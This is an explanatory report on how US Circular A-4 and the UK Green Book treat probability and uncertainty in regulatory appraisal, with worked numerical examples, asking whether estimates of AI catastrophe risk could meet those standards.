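# Probability and uncertainty requirements in US and UK regulatory analysis, and whether estimates of AI catastrophe could meet them

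## The guidance documents and the ideas they use

In a regulatory impact analysis, a government agency estimates the benefits and costs of a proposed rule and its alternatives. The agency writes the analysis before the rule takes effect, so nearly every figure in it is a forecast, such as how many firms will comply, what compliance will cost them, and how many accidents or illnesses the rule will prevent. Governments publish guidance on how to make these estimates, including how to deal with uncertainty. The main US text is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President. The main UK text is the Green Book, from HM Treasury, the finance ministry.

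Analysts have records of most harms in such analyses. They can count road deaths or cases of food poisoning and estimate how a rule would change the count. No such record exists for an AI catastrophe, meaning here an event caused by AI systems that kills a very large number of people, up to human extinction. Researchers and forecasters have still estimated its probability, and a government that wanted to justify an AI safety rule with one of those estimates would have to use it in this kind of analysis. Whether it could do so depends on the conditions the guidance sets for probabilities and on how much weight agencies must give the guidance.

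### Who writes the analysis and who reviews it

In the United States, the agency that drafts a rule also writes the analysis. President Clinton gave this duty its present form in Executive Order 12866, which he signed on 30 September 1993. According to Lisa Robinson, a specialist in benefit-cost analysis at Harvard, agencies have done this analysis for more than 40 years under this order and its predecessors (Robinson (2025), *Guidance Is Not Enough*). The order originally required the full analysis chiefly for rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more.

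The order first requires the agency to identify the problem it means to solve, including any failure of markets or public institutions, and to assess how serious that problem is. *OMB Guidance Needs More Humility* (Dudley, 2023) treats this step as an essential check on needless regulation. The agency then compares ways of dealing with the problem and estimates what each would cost and achieve. Robinson recommends counting the inputs a rule requires, such as labour and materials, as costs, whoever pays for them, and counting its outcomes, such as fewer deaths or injuries, as benefits. Any new danger the rule creates counts as a negative benefit.

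The draft rule and its analysis then go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews significant rules and can send them back for more work. Until 2025, agencies that Congress had given some independence from the President, such as the Federal Trade Commission, were exempt from this review. President Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended the review to them, and OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires them to submit draft regulatory actions to OIRA before publication. An AI rule from the Federal Trade Commission would therefore go through the same review as one from a cabinet department.

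In the UK, the Treasury writes the Green Book, which departments use both to request money and to assess policies. Regulations also fall under the Better Regulation Framework, in which the department proposing a regulation assesses its effects, drawing on the Green Book for its methods. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent advisory body, gives an opinion on the quality of the assessment. The Green Book therefore covers more than Circular A-4, which applies only to regulations. US agencies use a separate document, Circular A-94, to analyse spending.

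### Circular A-4 from 1996 to 2026

Circular A-4 began as a 1996 "best practices" document, which OMB issued as guidance in 2000, reaffirmed in 2001 and refined into the circular on 17 September 2003 (Bolten (2003), in *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"*). OMB drafted the circular with the Council of Economic Advisers and put it through public comment, external peer review and review by other agencies. The circular applied to proposed rules that OIRA received after 31 December 2003 and to final rules it received after 31 December 2004.

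OMB proposed no changes to the 2003 Circular A-4 for twenty years, according to Febrizio, Hay and Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In April 2023 it published a draft (OMB 2023) and asked for comments by 6 June. It received 4,492, compared with 50 on a parallel draft of Circular A-94, according to Robinson, who also cites a study that found only 185 of the Circular A-4 comments to be both unique and substantive. The final text followed on 9 November 2023 and, according to the official notice (OMB 2023), superseded and rescinded the 2003 version. Among other changes, it gave agencies a way to account for society's aversion to risk. It applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to ordinary final rules from 1 January 2025, according to *U.S. Final Circular A-4* (2023), a notice from a programme on regulation at LUMSA, an Italian university.

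OMB revoked the 2023 Circular A-4 in February 2025, under an executive order that President Trump had signed on 31 January. The Federal Register printed the order, Executive Order 14192, six days later as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Robinson places the rescission in January, and EPI's *EO Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, a summary by the Economic Policy Institute, also treats the order itself as the rescission. But section 6(b) of the order, quoted in CEI's *Zero to prosperity?*, states that the director of OMB "shall revoke" the 2023 Circular, so the director still had to act. The director did so in memorandum M-25-15, which OMB's list of memoranda dates to 12 February 2025. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes the memorandum as revoking the 2023 text and reinstating that of 2003.

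By then, the 2023 Circular had applied to proposed rules for less than a year and to ordinary final rules for six weeks. Few analyses can have followed it from start to finish, so there is little evidence of how its new provisions would have worked in practice.

After Circular A-4 was withdrawn, Robinson noted that the revised Circular A-94 remained in place despite its similarity to A-4. On 8 April 2025 OMB's director revoked the revised A-94 with immediate effect and reinstated the text of 29 October 1992, keeping only an appendix of current discount rates (Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

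OMB does not appear to have proposed a new Circular A-4 since M-25-15. Its list of memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, contains no later memorandum on the subject. A new draft could still be in preparation without appearing on that list, because OMB announced its 2023 draft through a notice in the Federal Register. Agencies now have to work from the 2003 text.

Executive Order 14192 also limits what a favourable analysis can achieve. For each new rule an agency must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and for the fiscal year 2025 the total incremental cost of new regulations, including repeals, had to be significantly below zero, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Because the limit applies to costs alone, a rule with benefits many times its costs still counts against it, and the agency has to find offsetting repeals elsewhere. The case for a rule against a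 catastrophe rests entirely on its benefits, so the limit is a considerable obstacle that no estimate of probability can remove.

### The Green Book from 2003 to 2026

The UK government's page *The Green Book* (2013) uses "appraisal" to mean assessing the costs, benefits and risks of the different ways government might reach an objective. The Treasury has revised its appraisal guidance several times. The older 2003 and 2022 editions have been withdrawn but remain available from the National Archives for study.

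The current edition of the Green Book dates from 5 February 2026 and follows a 2025 government review. It is far shorter than its predecessor. The Treasury merged most of the annexes into the main text, rewrote the treatment of value for money and benefit-cost ratios, and dropped the word "evaluation" from the subtitle. Much commentary on the Green Book predates this edition, so references to the 2022 annexes may be out of date. The text that US analysts now use dates from 2003, so apparent disagreements between US and UK guidance about method may reflect the difference in age.

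### What force the guidance has

OMB's *Circulars* defines a circular as instructions or information for federal agencies that is expected to have effect for two years or more, although the 2023 Circular A-4 lasted fifteen months. Circulars bind agencies because the President directs the agencies and because OIRA can hold up a rule whose analysis falls short. Courts do not enforce them, because Executive Order 12866 expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and a circular issued under the order has no more force than the order itself. But a party that challenges a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make rules, can attack errors in an analysis on which the agency relied.

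The guidance also does not displace duties that Congress sets in statutes. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*, a 2026 legal commentary, gives the example of the Clean Air Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets many standards without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. In a rule of 15 January 2026, the EPA said it would stop putting money values on avoided health effects while it considered other techniques, though it would still quantify emissions. It said the old figures had conveyed more certainty than was justified. Critics replied that the agency was now treating its safeguards as if they had no benefits. According to the commentary, the change affected an analysis done under executive orders and left the statutory test unchanged. If an agency may set aside air pollution figures because they look too certain, even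 though they rest on decades of health data, it is unlikely to be more lenient with an estimate of AI risk that has no such data.

OMB can also relax its requirements for only some kinds of action. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* reports that in October 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of OIRA, encouraged agencies to justify repealing rules with legal arguments instead of impact analysis. His memorandum lacks the force of law but will probably have substantial influence, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. It would not help a new AI safety rule, which would add a regulation rather than repeal one.

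An agency can bind itself more firmly by regulation. On 27 April 2026 the Department of Transportation added a cost-benefit requirement to its own regulations, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*. Each of its rulemakings must now include a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned finding that the expected impact or the safety need makes one unnecessary. The department would need another rulemaking to change this requirement, whereas a memorandum was enough to change Circular A-4.

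It is debatable whether a memorandum was enough to reinstate the 2003 text of Circular A-4. The circular rests partly on the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act of 2000, which requires OMB to report to Congress on the benefits and costs of federal rules, issue guidelines that standardise how agencies measure them, and arrange independent, external peer review of those guidelines. A critic can argue that if Circular A-4 serves as the guidelines, OMB may not replace one version with another without such a review. OMB spent seven months on comment and review in 2023, but issued the 2025 memorandum twelve days after the order. The obvious reply is that the reinstated text had already been through public comment and peer review in 2003, and that the Act does not require a second round. This seems a fair answer on the letter of the statute but a weaker one on its purpose. Cordes (2026), one of eight invited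 reviewers of the 2023 draft, thinks that research on benefit-cost analysis had by then developed enough to warrant a substantial update, and a review from 2003 could not have taken that research into account.

Robinson reports that agencies often ignore requirements of Circular A-4, and that many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs. Some contain no figures for benefits. She cannot tell how much of this is due to missing data, lack of time, disagreement, or fear of undermining a policy that the administration wants. According to the Circular itself, no formula yields a good analysis, and the work takes professional judgement. So an estimate of AI risk might fail to meet the written standard and still be no worse than much of what agencies publish.

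### Four ideas

The guidance assumes knowledge of a few concepts from probability and economics. The first is expected value, the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a cyclist has a bicycle worth £600 and a 1 in 50 chance of losing it to a thief this year. Her expected loss is £600 × 1/50 = £12. By this measure, a better lock that halves the chance is worth £6 a year to her, although she will actually lose either £600 or nothing. Someone who ranks options by expected value alone is risk neutral, and someone who would pay more than £6 a year for the lock is, to that extent, risk averse.

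A probability distribution gives the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as a list or a curve, so it includes information that an average leaves out. For example, a commuter's journey might take 30 minutes on ten working days out of twenty, 40 minutes on eight, and 90 minutes on two. The expected journey is 40 minutes, but if she always allows 40 minutes, she will be 50 minutes late on one day in ten, which she could not have known from the average alone.

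Both examples assume that somebody has counted thefts or journeys. Often nobody has, or there is nothing to count. A couple selling their house may think the sale is 70 per cent likely to go through by Friday. This particular sale happens only once, so their 70 per cent is a subjective probability, a measure of a person's degree of belief, rather than an observed frequency. Bets can give it a fairly exact meaning. The couple hold that belief if they would be equally happy with a prize for the sale going through by Friday or the same prize for drawing a red ball from a bag in which 70 of every 100 balls are red. Every existing probability of an AI catastrophe is at least partly subjective, because there is no series of past cases from which to calculate one.

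Analysts compare deaths with costs using the value of a statistical life (Robinson prefers "value per statistical life"). The figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, so the name is misleading in suggesting a price on a person. If a car buyer will pay at most $1,000 for a safety feature that lowers her chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, the value is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. Equivalently, 10,000 such buyers would together pay up to $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them.

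A made-up rule shows how the four fit together. It costs $60 million a year and protects a million people, but engineers disagree about how well it works. If it lowers each person's annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000, it prevents an average of ten deaths a year, a benefit worth $100 million. If it lowers the risk by only 1 in a million, it prevents an average of one, worth $10 million. An analyst who gives the two possibilities equal probability has a very simple distribution with an expected benefit of $55 million, so the rule fails by $5 million. If she instead gives the better case a probability of 60 per cent, the expected benefit rises to $64 million and the rule passes by $4 million, even though she has no new evidence and has only changed how strongly she believes in the better case.

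## When Circular A-4 requires a probability analysis

In the example of the $60 million rule, raising one probability from 50 to 60 per cent made a failing rule pass. The 2003 Circular A-4 deals with such cases in its section "Treatment of Uncertainty". Analysts should start this work early and cover both statistical variability, such as yearly changes in the number of road accidents, and incomplete knowledge, such as not knowing how far an economic activity will change the climate. How much more they must do depends mainly on the size of the rule.

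### Three levels of analysis

The simplest level is qualitative disclosure, in which the analyst describes in words the main uncertainties in the data and results. Suppose a food safety rule would cost $300 million a year and prevent an estimated 200,000 illnesses. The analyst might explain that many people with food poisoning never see a doctor, so the estimate of 200,000 could be too low.

Numerical sensitivity analysis goes further by recalculating the result with other plausible inputs. If preventing an illness is worth $2,000, the food rule has benefits of $400 million and passes, but at $1,000 the benefits drop to $200 million and the rule fails. The Circular calls the value at which the result changes, here $1,500, a switch point. Analysts usually vary one input at a time but can vary several together. Either way, they learn which values would reverse the result but not how probable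 those values are.

A formal probabilistic analysis supplies those probabilities. The analyst gives each uncertain input a distribution and combines these, often by Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random draws from each distribution), into a distribution of benefits and costs. She could then report, for example, an 80 per cent chance that the food rule's benefits exceed its costs. OMB recommends this level of analysis for complex rules with several large uncertainties, or where one uncertain effect feeds into the next. In its air pollution example, the uncertainties are the rule's effect on emissions, the effect of emissions on air quality, the effect of air quality on health, and the money value of better health. Where data are missing, experts can supply some of the distributions.

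The Circular applies mainly to rules that reach $100 million. *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, a memorandum Graham wrote as head of OIRA, calls these rules "economically significant". For rules between $100 million and $1 billion, agencies should use more rigorous methods as the stakes rise, especially when net benefits are close to zero. If the food rule had estimated benefits of $310 million, a small error could turn a gain into a loss, so the agency would need more than a paragraph of caveats. If the estimate were $900 million, and the most pessimistic plausible inputs still gave $500 million, a sensitivity analysis would be enough. The formal analysis becomes compulsory at $1 billion.

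OMB does not seem to have justified that figure. *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making*, a commentary by the advocacy group Center for Effective Government, called the threshold "seemingly arbitrary" and objected that OIRA had not explained it. OMB kept it at $1 billion when it rewrote the Circular in 2023, although US consumer prices had risen by roughly two thirds since the threshold was set, so the duty then covered considerably smaller rules in real terms.

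Either benefits or costs can take a rule over the threshold, so it is hard to say in advance whether an AI safety rule would need a formal analysis. Suppose a low-cost rule reduces the annual probability of an AI catastrophe that would kill a million people. At $10 million per statistical life, the loss would be $10 trillion. If the rule lowers the probability by 1 in 10,000, its expected benefit is $1 billion a year and the agency must do a formal analysis. If it lowers the probability by 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit is $100 million a year, which puts the rule at the bottom of the middle band. The agency therefore has to estimate the change in probability to find out whether it must do a formal analysis, unless the rule costs industry $1 billion a year or more, in which case the costs alone require one.

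### How strict the duty is

The 2003 Circular A-4 is inconsistent about what agencies must do for rules above $1 billion. It says that a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty "is required", but also that the agency "should try to provide some estimate" of the probability distribution of benefits and costs. An agency that tried to produce an estimate and failed would satisfy the second provision but perhaps not the first.

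The stricter reading has more support. The circular's descriptions of qualitative disclosure and sensitivity analysis both end by reminding agencies that rules above $1 billion require a formal treatment, so an agency can hardly claim that it thought a simpler method would do. OMB (2003) itself presented the provision this way in its report to Congress for 2003, which listed formal probability analysis of billion-dollar rules among the key features of the new guidance. Later specialists also treated it as a duty. Fraas and Morgenstern (2014), for example, call it "a requirement" in *Identifying the Analytical Implications of Alternative Regulatory Philosophies*.

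The looser reading rests on the word "try" and on a passage that allows agencies to present scenarios without probabilities when scientific uncertainty is very large. That passage contains no exception for billion-dollar rules. The two readings can be reconciled if an agency with a billion-dollar rule must attempt the analysis but need not produce a complete distribution. It would have to assign probabilities to the inputs for which it can defend them, and explain why it has not done so for the rest. It could not skip the exercise just because the subject is difficult. This seems the most natural reading, but only OIRA's reviewers can enforce it, and they can accept less.

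### What agencies have to report

Under the 2003 Circular A-4, an agency that can describe a probability distribution "must" give estimates of expected value, such as the mean and median. It should also give ranges, percentiles or other features of the distribution. If it reports only upper and lower bounds beside its best estimate, these should be the 95th and 5th percentiles if possible. The agency does not have to include detailed distributions in the accounting statement, the summary table of benefits and costs, but must provide them on request.

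An estimate also cannot be more precise than its most uncertain component. Both versions of the Circular give the example that a figure of $220 million implies rounding to within $5 million, while $222 million implies rounding to within $0.5 million. An analyst who multiplies a very rough probability by a precise value for each life saved should therefore not report the product to three significant figures.

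Worst-case estimates are usually inadequate because they leave out the rest of the distribution, which is needed to calculate an expected value. The 2003 text applies this to the cautious assumptions common in risk assessment. A toxicologist may deliberately overestimate a chemical's danger to set a safe limit, but an economist who uses that figure will overstate the benefits of the rule. Similarly, an agency could not use caution to justify basing the benefits of an AI rule on the highest published probability of catastrophe.

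These reporting rules work well for ordinary harms but can produce misleading figures for rare ones. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, has a 1 in 500 chance of happening in a given year, and would be prevented entirely by a proposed rule. The mean benefit is $2 billion a year. But the rule prevents nothing in 499 years out of 500, so the median benefit and the 5th and 95th percentiles are all zero. (Despite the Circular's wording, the median is the middle outcome, not an expected value.) A reader who saw only the percentiles would conclude that the rule had no benefit.

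The analyst can avoid this by treating the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The chance that the disaster happens this year is statistical variability, which she can average over. Her doubt about whether 1 in 500 is the right figure is incomplete knowledge, which she can show as a range. If she thinks the probability lies between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50, the expected benefit lies between $200 million and $20 billion. That range is wide, but it shows how uncertain she is, and for a rule against catastrophe it is much more useful than the other presentation.

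### Further research, delay and real options

When uncertainty significantly affects the conclusion about net benefits, the 2003 text tells agencies to consider further research before making a rule. They can treat waiting as one of the alternatives in the analysis. An agency that decides to go ahead should explain why the cost of getting more information, including any harm to the public during the delay, would exceed its value.

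The text refers here to "real options", a method that economists developed for investments. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices first. If it cannot recover the money it spends on the factory, that chance has value, and the company should count losing it as a cost of building now. OMB applies the same reasoning to rules when waiting will reduce the uncertainty and some of the costs are irreversible.

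Suppose a rule would make factories spend $400 million on equipment they could not resell. Its benefits are equally likely to be $900 million or $100 million, so adopting it now has an expected net benefit of $500 million − $400 million = $100 million. If a year's study would show which figure is right, the agency could wait and adopt the rule only if the benefits were $900 million, for an expected net benefit of ½ × ($900 million − $400 million) = $250 million. The option to wait is therefore worth $150 million, before subtracting the cost of the study and the harm done during the year. If those total more than $150 million, the agency should act at once.

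An opponent of AI regulation could cite this passage to argue for delay, since knowledge about AI is growing quickly, compliance may require large investments, and an agency that acts now has to explain why it did not wait. But waiting has value only if the agency learns what it needs to know. A year without a catastrophe does little to distinguish an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, though research on the systems themselves might do more. The harm from delay can also be large. If a catastrophe could cause a loss of $10 trillion, a delay that raised its probability by only 1.5 in 100,000 would cancel the $150 million option value in the example. The agency therefore needs some estimate of the probability to decide whether to wait for a better one.

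### What the 2023 text changed

OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) kept the three levels of analysis and the $1 billion figure but changed much of the wording around them.

| Subject | 2003 text (in force) | 2023 text (revoked) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of $1 billion or more | Formal analysis required | Formal analysis "when feasible and appropriate" |
| Middle band | $100 million to $1 billion | $200 million to $1 billion |
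| Net benefits close to zero | A particular reason for more rigour | More rigorous tools "may be especially helpful" if uncertainty is also substantial |
| Central estimates | Mean and median given as examples; compulsory where a distribution is possible | Mean or median given as examples; expected where feasible |
| Worst-case analysis | Not usually adequate | Of limited use |
| Result reverses under plausible assumptions | Analyse further which assumption is better | Generally consider doing so |
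| Detailed distributions | Available on request | No such provision |
| Going ahead despite serious uncertainty | Explain why more information is not worth its cost | No such duty |
| Highly uncertain effects | No explicit rule on leaving them out | Do not leave them out for that reason alone |

The new lower limit of the middle band followed an executive order of April 2023 that had raised the general threshold for significant rules. The softer wording on billion-dollar rules is harder to explain. In its explanation of the final text, OMB (2023) named two important changes to this section, both about risk aversion, but did not discuss the change from "required" to "when feasible and appropriate". That change may have been part of a general softening, since the instruction to begin work on uncertainty early also became a remark that doing so "will often be helpful". OMB rejected the view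 of some commenters who opposed quantitative methods for uncertainty altogether, so the change does not mean that it had given up on quantification. This disagreement is old. *The Challenges of Improving the Economic Analysis of Pending Regulations* (Fraas and Lutter, 2011) reports that advocates of more regulation argue that benefit-cost analysis loses information about what regulation achieves, while economists have tried to answer such criticism by improving the analysis.

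The 2023 wording was stricter in one respect, because agencies had to "provide an estimate" of the distribution rather than "try" to provide one. But an agency could avoid this by showing that an estimate was not feasible, and it would have had a fair case for an AI catastrophe. Under the 2003 text, difficulty may excuse an incomplete result, but the agency must still attempt the analysis.

OMB argued in 2023 that an estimate based on the available evidence is often more accurate than leaving an uncertain effect out, which assumes it is zero. Supporters of an AI rule could have cited this directly, but opponents would have cited OMB's instruction in the same paragraph to be particularly careful with "highly speculative" effects. Now that the 2003 text is back in force, supporters have to rely on its more general instruction to analyse important uncertainties.

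The 2003 version of Circular A-4 discusses real options mainly in terms of money that firms cannot recover, which is a reason to wait before regulating. The 2023 version gives the examples of an endangered species and an exhaustible resource, and warns that delay may be especially harmful when a rule protects against irreversible harm. Human extinction is irreversible, so the 2023 version would have suited the case for an AI rule better. An agency can still make the argument today, because the 2003 version tells agencies to analyse the harm from delay carefully, but it has to raise the point about irreversible harm itself.

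Febrizio and colleagues found a smaller change between the draft and the final 2023 text. The draft still said that agencies need not report distributions in detail in the accounting statement. The final text dropped this sentence, which was all that remained of the 2003 rule on making distributions available.

### How far agencies comply

*Not a Sure Thing* (Krupnick, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2006) is the closest look at early practice. The EPA paid Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, to advise on how to meet the new requirement, and the institute published the results in this report. It reviews a handful of EPA analyses, including those for diesel engines in off-road vehicles, the Clean Air Interstate Rule and the Clean Air Mercury Rule. Apart from then-recent ones, many EPA analyses offered only a qualitative discussion or a sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity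 analyses usually used the highest and lowest plausible values of key inputs, which tends to produce very unlikely outcomes, and decision makers generally gave them little weight.

The newer analyses were better. Krupnick and colleagues call the 2005 analysis for the mercury rule a major improvement because the EPA included uncertainty in its main estimates of exposure and benefits. But the Circular cannot explain all of the improvement. The EPA had already used formal uncertainty analysis for the diesel rule, which took effect in 2004, before the Circular applied to final rules. It had also published principles for Monte Carlo analysis in 1997, and the National Research Council had urged it in 2002 to do more. These analyses are also too few, and too concentrated on air pollution, to show what share of billion-dollar rules met the requirement.

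To test whether a full analysis was possible, the team carried one out for an imaginary rule that tightened the limit on nitrogen oxides from power stations. The analysis included uncertainty about population, natural gas prices, and how pollution travels from its source to the people who breathe it. The team used Monte Carlo simulation and scenarios to account for uncertainty in both the inputs and the models. Because complex information can confuse or even paralyse decision-makers, they showed a simplified version to seven former presidential appointees at the EPA and asked which policy they would choose. The exercise shows that analysts can do this work when they have established models of each step. For an AI catastrophe, an agency would first have to build and defend such models.

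Evidence from other agencies is less specific. Williams (2012), in a letter to a committee of the House of Representatives, described a project that had scored more than 125 proposed rules. Reviewers gave each rule 0 to 5 points on 12 criteria drawn from Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4. The average for 2008 to 2010 was 28 points out of 60, which Williams called an "F". The letter came from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours less regulation. The score covers the whole analysis, including whether the agency claimed to have used the analysis, so an agency could score badly overall and still treat uncertainty well, or the reverse. The low average still fits Robinson's more recent report that agencies often ignore parts of the Circular.

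In January 2026, the EPA decided to stop putting money values on avoided health effects. The Circular also warns against the false precision that concerned the EPA, but its remedy is to report the uncertainty, with a distribution if possible. An agency that gives no money value for a rule's main benefit cannot produce a full distribution of the rule's net benefits, however good its health data.

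## How the Green Book handles uncertainty

Circular A-4 requires a formal probability analysis for rules of $1 billion or more. The guidance on risk in HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2022)* and its replacement, *The Green Book (2026)*, sets no monetary threshold above which a department must run a simulation, though a department could adopt one in its own supplementary guidance.

The depth of the analysis depends instead on proportionality, by which the Treasury means that the effort should match a proposal's "scale, cost, complexity and risk". HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that the previous edition gave little detail on what counted as proportionate, and said that replacing a £1 million IT system was unlikely to need as much analysis as a national transport scheme costing billions. The review promised more clarity, but the new edition's paragraph on proportionality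 has no figures either. The principle is especially hard to apply to a cheap rule against a very large danger, because the low cost suggests a short analysis and the high risk a long one.

### What the Treasury requires

Analysts must consider risk and uncertainty when they judge value for money, but they can choose most of their methods. The Treasury's choice of "must", "should" or "can" is the best guide to how binding each instruction is.

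| Tool | 2026 edition | Change in the guidance on risk since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism-bias adjustment | Required | Formerly recommended |
| Costing of identified risks | Recommended | Probabilities now optional; worked examples gone |
| Sensitivity analysis and switching values | Recommended, at least for the preferred option | Same minimum; new worked examples in supplementary guidance |
| Scenario analysis | Permitted | Little change |
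| Decision trees | Permitted | Condition that analysts can estimate the probabilities gone |
| Real options analysis | Permitted | Worked example gone; warning about spurious accuracy added |
| Monte Carlo simulation | Permitted; costly and risky proposals "may require" such methods | Conditions for its use gone |

### Optimism bias

People who plan projects tend to underestimate costs and durations and overestimate benefits. The Treasury calls this optimism bias, and its 2026 Green Book requires analysts to correct for it at the outset by raising estimated costs and durations and lowering estimated benefits. Ideally, analysts base the size of the correction on their department's own records. If a department's past road schemes cost an average of 20 per cent more than it forecast, it adds 20 per cent to the estimate for the next one. A department without such records can use generic percentages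 from the Treasury's supplementary guidance.

The method needs no probabilities and allows for unforeseen problems, but it relies on comparable past projects. A department proposing an AI safety rule could check how far it had misjudged the compliance costs of earlier regulations, but it would have no record of how well earlier rules had prevented AI catastrophes. The generic percentages would not help much, because in 2022 the Treasury had none for benefits.

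Estimates of "business as usual", the Treasury's term for what would happen without the proposal, can also be biased. The Treasury warns that overestimating the risks of business as usual makes government action look too attractive. An AI catastrophe is one of those risks, so a department that set its probability too high would exaggerate the benefits of its rule.

### A £100 million project

*Examples of appraisal calculations* (HM Treasury, 2026) works through the adjustment. A department plans an unusual civil engineering project costing £100 million. The maximum generic uplift for such projects, 66 per cent, brings the estimate to £166 million. The analysts then identify a specific risk that would add £30 million to the cost. They change the design to prevent it, which adds £10 million and brings the project's cost before uplift to £110 million. They subtract the full £30 million from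 the £66 million uplift, and the remaining £36 million becomes the contingency, which helps the department decide how much to hold in reserve. The total estimate is now £146 million.

This example gives no probability, although the decision depends on one. Spending £10 million to prevent a £30 million overrun is worthwhile, on expected value, only if the overrun is more than one-third likely. HM Treasury's 2022 edition did use probabilities, valuing each identified risk at its cost multiplied by its likelihood. If the overrun is 50 per cent likely, the 2022 method values it at £15 million. The two methods compare as follows.

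| £ million | 2022 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| Risk prevented: project cost | 110 | 110 |
| Risk prevented: contingency | 66 − 15 = 51 | 66 − 30 = 36 |
| Risk prevented: total | 161 | 146 |
| Risk left in place: project cost | 100 | 100 |
| Risk left in place: contingency | (66 − 15) + 15 = 66 | 66 + 15 = 81 |
| Risk left in place: total | 166 | 181 |

Under the 2022 method, preventing the risk lowers the total by £5 million, which is correct because the department spends £10 million to avoid an expected loss of £15 million. Under the 2026 method, prevention lowers the total by £35 million, more than the overrun would cost if it were certain to happen. This is because the new formula, read literally, adds any remaining risk to the full uplift, which already allows for such risks. A department that followed the formula would therefore overvalue prevention. The Treasury may not have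 intended this result, since it offers its example only as an illustration and does not work through the case where the risk remains.

### Probabilities for identified risks

The change in the example reflects a change in the main text. HM Treasury wrote in 2022 that costing a risk "requires objectively based estimates of the percentage likelihood" that it will occur. One example was a building estimated to cost £50 million, with a 60 per cent chance of costing that much, a 10 per cent chance of costing £45 million and a 30 per cent chance of costing £55 million. The most likely overrun was zero, but the expected overrun was £1 million.

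Under HM Treasury's 2026 edition, analysts should still include the cost of risks, but they "may sometimes" use an expected value and may be unable to calculate one robustly. The Treasury now describes estimating probabilities as "often challenging and subjective" and mentions objective evidence as one option. A reviewer could have used the 2022 edition to reject a subjective probability of an AI catastrophe because it had no objective basis, but the 2026 text gives less support for that objection.

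The Treasury does not explain how to tell a good subjective probability from a bad one. Neither edition's guidance on risk describes a procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. The 2022 edition referred readers to the Aqua Book, a government guide, for standards of analytical modelling and quality assurance.

The new definition of a central estimate is less helpful for rare harms. Analysts should normally give the most likely value and a range of reasonable values around it, or a "P90", the value that 90 per cent of outcomes do not exceed. Like the percentiles in Circular A-4, these figures can leave out a rare disaster. An accident with a 1 in 200 chance each year has only about a 5 per cent chance of happening over ten years, the standard period for appraising a regulation. The most likely loss and the P90 are therefore both zero, however much damage the accident would do.

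The Treasury warns that confidence intervals and P90 values often fail to capture "tail risks", which are rare outcomes with extreme costs, such as a pandemic. It tells analysts to consider these risks "proportionately" but does not say which figure to report instead. The obvious candidate is the expected value, which analysts are free to use.

In 2022 the Treasury gave more advice on rare harms, though not all of it would have favoured an AI rule. Analysts had to enter unlikely but serious risks in a risk register, so that the decision-maker knew about them. The list of ways to manage risk included the precautionary principle, the idea that some outcomes are bad enough to justify precautions even when they are very unlikely. But the Treasury also used the discount rate to account for some unforeseeable catastrophes, so analysts did not have to cost them separately. The 2026 section on risk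 no longer mentions the precautionary principle. Supporters of an AI rule can no longer quote the principle from that section, but they have lost little else, because it was never a guide to how much a precaution should cost.

### Sensitivity analysis and switching values

The Green Book requires at least a sensitivity analysis with switching values for every preferred option. In one of HM Treasury's worked examples, a small project has a net present social value (discounted benefits minus discounted costs) of £582,000. This falls to £507,000 if equipment costs 20 per cent more than expected, and to £432,000 if it costs 40 per cent more. The value stays positive in all three cases, so uncertainty about equipment costs does not affect the decision.

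Circular A-4 calls switching values "switch points". In this project the initial investment is £2 million, and the net value falls to zero if the investment rises to £2,582,000. That 29 per cent overrun is less than half the 66 per cent uplift for unusual civil engineering, so the margin would be thin if this were a project of that kind.

Analysts can also use switching values for benefits they cannot express in money. They work out how much the benefit would have to be worth for the proposal to break even, then explain whether that value is likely "based on past evidence", as HM Treasury puts it. An analyst could calculate the break-even value of preventing an AI catastrophe as easily as that of any other benefit. Explaining whether that value is likely would be harder, because there is no past evidence of such events and the explanation would have to rest on theory or experts' opinions.

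Scenario analysis is another way to appraise a proposal without probabilities. Analysts usually choose the scenarios themselves, but the Treasury's supplementary guidance supplies them for climate change. Analysts appraise a proposal against 2°C of warming if its time horizon ends before 2040, and consider at least 2°C and 4°C if it ends later. They do not have to decide how likely each is. The Treasury could prescribe scenarios for AI in the same way, so that departments at least used the same ones, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

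### Decision trees and real options

A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in the order they occur, with a probability and a payoff for each branch. It is useful when an early decision limits later ones. HM Treasury's 2022 Green Book used a decision tree to explain real options, with an example from the environment department.

There is a 50% chance that climate change will make a river flood badly. A full flood wall costs 100 and brings benefits of 170 if the flooding is bad, but nothing otherwise. Its expected net value is ½ × (170 − 100) + ½ × (−100) = −15, so the government should not build it. The government could instead lay foundations now for 60 and, if the flooding turns out to be bad, add the wall later for 50, or 40 after discounting. The expected net value is then ½ × (170 − 60 − 40) + ½ × (−60) = +5. This option is worthwhile because the government can wait to see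 how the climate changes before it pays for the wall.

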